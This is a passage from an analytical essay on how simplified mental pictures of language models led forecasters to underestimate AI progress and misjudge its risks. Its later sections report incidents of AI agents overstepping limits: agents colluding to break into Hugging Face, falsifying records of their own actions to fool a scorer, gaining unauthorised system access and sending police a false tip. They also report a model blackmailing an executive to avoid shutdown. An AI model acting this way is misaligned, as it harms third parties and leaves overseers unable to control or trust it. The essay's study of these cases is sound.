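The four failures are related, because all four results depend on the same general improvement in language models. Someone who underestimated that improvement would have missed all of them. Across all 38 settled questions, including ones about climate and weapons, individual forecasters did no better than a formula that extended the current trend.

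The superforecasters also underestimated how soon AI would do their own job. According to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, their median forecast in February 2026 was that AI would pass them on one benchmark by 2028, and they were the most optimistic group in the survey. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that in a Metaculus contest that summer, a team of ten professionals led a team of the ten best AI forecasters by only 0.26 points per question, which was not statistically significant. A year earlier the gap had been about 20 points.

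### FrontierMath and the Millennium problems

FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems that the research group Epoch AI introduced in November 2024, when no model could solve 2% of them. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compares his own and other people's forecasts with what happened. In August 2025 he joined a forecasting panel and predicted that models would solve 32% of FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, which was more optimistic than most of the panel. Models reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

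Todd gives two reasons for his mistake. He had assumed that progress, which sped up in 2024, might slow down again. He also had not appreciated that raising a score from 2% to 4% can take as much progress as raising it from 10% to 20%.

To see why this matters, suppose the odds of solving a problem double at regular intervals. Starting from 2%, the score rises as follows:

2, 4, 8, 14, 25, 40, 57, 72, 84, 91, 95.

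A straight line through the first four scores would give 42% at the end instead of 95%. The real scores rose somewhat faster than this curve. They went from 2% to 40% in five doublings over about thirteen months, then from 40% to 94% in another four and a half doublings over about nine months.

Other forecasts on Todd's list were also too low. He had predicted that models would score 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a hard programming test, by the end of 2026, but they reached 53% a year before that. The evaluation group METR measures the length of software tasks, in hours of a skilled person's work, that models can complete 80% of the time. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives median forecasts of 3 to 3.5 hours for the end of 2026, made when the record was 1.5 hours. Todd says that models passed three hours in April. In *Hurtling through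 2026* (2026), a forecaster who had made a similar prediction in January found it clearly too cautious by early March.

The largest forecasting error was about unsolved mathematics problems. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 AI researchers estimated when AI would solve a problem on the level of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous problems with a million-dollar prize for each. Their median answer was about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one of the seven, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026. The Riemann proof settled another in November. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, had reported a median expert estimate of a 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040.

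Todd had put the chance at 7% by the end of 2027. He says he expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having original insights. People who picture AI as a parrot expect something similar, although Todd was more optimistic about AI than nearly everyone else on the panel.

### Forecasts that were too high

Forecasters have also expected too much from AI. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun, said that "people should stop training radiologists now". He thought it was obvious that neural networks would do better than radiologists within five years, though he said it might take ten. Five years later, hospitals were still hiring radiologists. At the Mayo Clinic, their number grew by 55% between 2016 and 2025, The New York Times reported. Hinton told the newspaper that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only the analysis of images.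 His forecast relied on a small picture of the job, which also includes deciding which scans a patient needs, carrying out procedures and talking to other doctors.

Predictions about self-driving cars failed in a similar way. In October 2016 Elon Musk said that a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017. In 2019 he promised a million robotaxis the next year. Ford planned to put a car without a steering wheel into commercial service in 2021, but in 2022 it shut down the company developing the software. Driverless taxis began carrying the public in Phoenix in 2020, but on a far smaller scale than predicted. Most of the remaining work lay in handling rare situations, so a car that could handle an ordinary trip was further from finished than it seemed.

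An older forecast was based on a small picture of the mind. In 1965 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. He and Allen Newell believed that people think by manipulating symbols, much as their own programs did. If thinking were that simple, a machine that could do all of it would be close.

Todd found that leaders of AI companies had been slightly too optimistic in recent years. He thought it would have been about right to assume that whatever they expected in six months would take six to eighteen months. Even the participants in the 2022 tournament, who had greatly underestimated progress in AI, were too optimistic about climate technology. They expected machines to remove 0.32 to 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air each year by 2024, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. In Steinhardt's contest,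 progress was slower than forecast on only one benchmark, which tested whether image classifiers could withstand deliberate attempts to fool them.

### How much blame the pictures deserve

The failed predictions don't by themselves show that small pictures make people underestimate AI. People remember a prediction like the one about "three plus five" because it failed so quickly, and nobody keeps a list of the times a critic correctly predicted that a model would get something wrong. The table above has the same problem, since it contains the predictions that became well known.

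The group forecasts are better evidence, because the organisers chose the questions before anyone knew the answers. They also provide a rough comparison group, since nobody required the superforecasters to think of a model as a parrot. The superforecasters were paid or praised for accuracy, yet they gave the actual results an average probability of less than 10%. Todd expected rapid progress and still guessed low. He attributes this mostly to misreading trends and percentages, a kind of mistake people also make with other quantities that grow exponentially. So most of the error about the speed of progress probably has causes other than small mental pictures of computation.

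Small mental pictures are more to blame for claims that language models would never do something than for errors in probabilistic forecasts. Steinhardt's forecasters were badly wrong in 2022, but they had given a range of probabilities, and a year later the better forecasts were close. Bender and Koller ruled out success for any pure language model, and LeCun ruled it out even for a GPT-5000. Someone who believes that a fact is missing from text altogether has no reason to change a forecast when the next model is ten times larger. Both claims were mistaken about what a network can learn from text, and picturing a system that only sees words doesn't help anyone work that out.

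Some forecasters may also have had a small picture in mind without mentioning it. Robert de Neufville, a professional forecaster, wrote in 2025 that language models could not compete with the best people at forecasting. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville 2026), he explains that he had doubted they were the right tool because they did not seem good at producing insights near the frontiers of human knowledge. He changed his mind once they began solving open problems in mathematics. His 2025 statement was probably true at the time, so it wasn't a failed prediction, but it shows how an idea about what models are can shape a forecast.

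Researchers could test how much these pictures affect forecasts by using the 1.7 million words of forecasters' reasons that Murphy and colleagues' panel had collected by 2025. They could mark every forecast whose author describes models as retrieving, imitating or merely predicting words, and compare its error with that of other forecasts on the same question. If both groups were equally far off, the pictures would not explain the general underestimate. If the marked forecasts were worse, the difference would be a first estimate of how much error the pictures add.

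## Do small pictures mislead about risk?

People also use small pictures to judge whether language models could be dangerous. A common argument is that a model only predicts text, so it cannot deceive anyone, make a plan or pursue a goal.

### From mechanism to harmlessness

The investor Marc Andreessen argued along these lines in his 2023 essay "Why AI Will Save the World". He described AI as mathematics and code, wrote that it "doesn't have goals", and said it would no more come alive than a toaster would. Yann LeCun reached a similar conclusion for different reasons. In October 2024 he told The Wall Street Journal that fears of AI soon becoming powerful enough to endanger people were "complete B.S." He thought the models of the time just predicted the next word and lacked a cat's ability to plan.

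LeCun's argument is about ability, so better models can weaken it. Andreessen's depends on the false premise that only something with real desires can deceive people or work against them. A cuckoo's egg fools another bird into raising the chick, though the egg has no intentions. A chess program works towards checkmate against any defence, and it can beat people whether or not it wants to win. In 2012 faulty trading software cost the American firm Knight Capital about $440 million in 45 minutes.

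A model that produces only text can still cause harm if other programs act on that text. In an agent, for example, the model might write a command to delete a file. Another program then runs the command, which deletes the file, and the result goes into the model's next input.

Text prediction even gives some reason to expect bad behaviour, because people have written a great deal about liars, blackmailers and machines that refuse to be switched off. In a 2025 experiment, Anthropic had models manage a fictional company's email. The emails showed that an executive planned to shut the model down and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail him in 96% of runs. A real executive would have received the same threat even if, as a critic can fairly say, the plot invites this ending and the model simply continued the story.

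Anthropic has since reported substantial progress in reducing misbehaviour in the original blackmail tests. In its later case studies, one agent altered records and another hid a change to a program.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks. Each agent had to break into a practice program through one specified flaw. The benchmark's developers estimate that 30% to 40% of the programs can't be broken into that way, which means that many agents had an impossible task.

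OpenAI intended the agents to work separately, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages. About 700 then attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and gained access to its servers. OpenAI did not know its agents were doing this, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, then spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' messages and written reasoning. They were Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They looked at 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. Of these, 97 showed an interest in the program that would score their work, 89 in finding solutions or records of earlier attempts, and 21 in helping other agents.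 Learning about the scorer seemed to be the main motive for about 60%. ("Motive" here means a pattern in what the agents wrote and did, whether or not they wanted anything in the full sense.)

Wijk and colleagues are much surer of what the agents did than of why they did it. An AI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, classified the agents' motives, and the investigators had no time to check its classifications closely. About 5% of the agents involved were also GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's written reasoning can be inaccurate too. For example, Claude said it had carried the 1 in a sum it had done another way.

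But the agents' behaviour supports the same conclusion. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary with the same title, notes that within four hours they had a general way to produce correct answers. They then spent days trying to make those answers look legitimate, because they had inferred from the ExploitGym paper that the scorer would check how they got them. OpenAI had set up no such check. Agents that cared only about the right answer would have had no reason to continue.

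The agents often wrote that the attack was outside their task. One noted this and added, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few held back, including one that refused to take part. In about 1,300 transcripts, the investigators found only three to six cases where an agent considered telling a human or reporting the behaviour elsewhere.

At least 20% of the agents showed interest in falsifying the records of their own actions, and about 7% did so, in small and obvious tests. Their reasoning was nearly always about fooling the scorer. Greenblatt says they rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans, but a false record misleads whoever reads it, whatever the motive.

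The investigation had other limits. It did not cover how training had produced the behaviour. OpenAI restricted it to seven questions and to a period ending on 13 July, and could remove confidential material. In the discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* on the forum LessWrong, readers objected that such an arrangement should not be called independent. The investigators say that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note otherwise.

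### A false tip to the police

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes less serious cases, some on US government websites. Claude exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms, and worked around restrictions to get data that required payment or a special code. Anthropic judged that the cases had minimal real-world impact.

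In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Anthropic had assigned it to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the message, in which the model wrote that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description" near the scene, though the website didn't describe a perpetrator. The police system flagged the tip as spam, and nobody investigated it.

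A person who did this would probably be malicious or disturbed. The assignment suggests a more ordinary explanation for the model's behavior: the page had a form, and the model filled it in with the kind of thing people write on such forms. Anthropic had told the model not to log in, enter personal data, make purchases or submit anything destructive, but had not ruled out submitting forms. This explanation is an inference from the instructions, not from an examination of the network.

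Anthropic has said more about motive in earlier, more serious incidents, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the real internet. The trade publication The Next Web concluded in *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* that the cause "was not a model deciding to break out".

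That is true but incomplete. Anthropic also found that Claude tended to disregard or misread evidence that it was on the real internet, which the company called biased reasoning. It called a second problem recklessness, meaning a willingness to do harm in the narrow pursuit of a task. Neither problem requires a wish to escape or to hurt anyone. These are Anthropic's judgements about its own models, and it has agreed to let METR investigate independently.

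A configuration mistake can't explain a later case, because the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access for a test. The model had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In nine of 43 runs, it took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Anthropic had searched about 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found only four incidents of the severity it was looking for. The rate across all transcripts is therefore a poor guide to what a model will do when it has a hard task, an internet connection and no safeguards against hacking.

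### The parrot paper's warnings

"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" warned in 2021 that language models could cause harm, and several of the harms it described have since occurred. In 2023 its authors answered an open letter about the risks of powerful AI by writing that harms "follow from the acts of people and corporations deploying automated systems".

**Bias.** In a 2024 study in *Nature*, Valentin Hofmann and colleagues asked language models to sentence hypothetical murder defendants based on a short statement. The models chose the death penalty about 28% of the time when the statement was in African American English and about 23% when it was in standard American English. Training on human feedback had made the models' explicit remarks about Black people more positive but had not removed this prejudice about dialect. The models are old now, but the result shows that a polite answer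 to a direct question is weak evidence that the bias is gone.

Language models can write fluent text that is false. By the end of 2025, a database kept by the legal researcher Damien Charlotin listed more than 500 court cases involving material that AI had made up, often citations of cases that don't exist. The false police tip is an even clearer example, because its description referred to nothing. How often this happens depends partly on training. In 2025 OpenAI compared two of its models on short factual questions. One answered nearly all of them and got 75% wrong, while the other declined to answer about half and got 26% of the full set wrong. Both gave about the same number of correct answers.

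Even experts can come to rely on fluent text they can't check. The investigators of the Hugging Face attack had too many transcripts to read, so AI agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis for them. One agent reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. Another described a plainly deceptive act without making the deception clear. The investigators knew about these weaknesses but still had to defer to the agents a good deal.

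The 2021 paper described a scenario in which extremists add fake people to online discussions. In 2025 it emerged that researchers at the University of Zurich had posted more than 1,000 AI-written comments on a Reddit debating forum, some in the voices of invented people such as a trauma counsellor, to test whether the comments changed readers' minds.

So far, these harms have probably affected far more people than break-ins by agents have. Most of the harms occur when a person believes what they read. At Hugging Face, software carried out the commands without anyone having to believe anything. People who worry only about gullible readers would have had little reason to watch the agents.

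The emphasis on people and companies still applies to the attack. OpenAI chose the tasks, deliberately turned off its anti-hacking filters for the tests, and ran the agents on a system that let them communicate. Bender could accept every fact in the investigators' account and still hold OpenAI responsible rather than the agents.

### A small person inside

People can also make the opposite mistake and picture a little person inside the machine. The evidence is mixed on whether this makes them trust a chatbot more.

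In a 2025 experiment, Clara Colombatto, Jonathan Birch and Stephen Fleming asked 410 people what mental capacities a language model has, then let them use its advice to revise their answers to a task. People who rated the model as more intelligent took its advice more often, while those who credited it with more feelings and experiences took it slightly less often. These are correlations, so they don't show that beliefs about the model's mind changed how much anyone trusted it.

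In a 2024 experiment, Sunnie Kim and colleagues varied the wording of an AI system's answers while 404 people used it to help answer medical questions. When the system's answers began with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with it less and got more questions right. Impersonal phrases, such as "It's not clear, but", had a weaker effect. So a system that speaks like a person can sometimes make people more careful.

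The picture causes clearer mistakes when people use it to predict what a model will do. One reader of the Hugging Face investigation asked for the name of the agent that had refused to join, so that people could honour virtuous agents. Another thanked an agent for vetoing a plan to email a researcher under false pretences, but noted that the same agent had found the login details that started the attack. If a person's conscience had led them to veto the email, we would expect it to have stopped them from helping with the attack earlier.

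About 95% of these agents were copies of a single model, so they were not individuals with different characters in the usual sense. The one that refused and the hundreds that joined were mostly the same network given different text, and an overseer would learn more by asking what in that text led to the refusal.

### What each picture would have led an overseer to expect

Suppose the person overseeing OpenAI's test had relied on just one picture. The expectations below are reconstructions, since nobody recorded such forecasts beforehand.

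| Picture | What the overseer would expect | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Lookup table | Agents try known methods and stop when none fits | They developed new methods together over several days |
| Autocomplete | Agents write plausible commands but soon lose the thread | Many kept working towards the same goal |
| Parrot | Agents falsely report success, and people may believe them | Some tested ways to falsify records, but the break-in was real |
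| Small person | Agents respect the limits of the task, or break them out of malice or for personal gain | They noted the limits and ignored them, mostly to learn about a scorer |
| Search for a passing score | Agents try any route to a pass, especially when the task is impossible | Broadly this, but some gave up their own chance of passing to help others |

The last picture works best, since it would have given the overseer reason to look for impossible tasks and protect the scorer. But it is also a small picture, and it doesn't explain why some agents sacrificed their own attempts. One agent had a very large budget left when others persuaded it to end its run so that they could learn about the scorer. A researcher told the investigators that OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate in some situations. That might explain the behavior, but checking was beyond the scope of the investigation.
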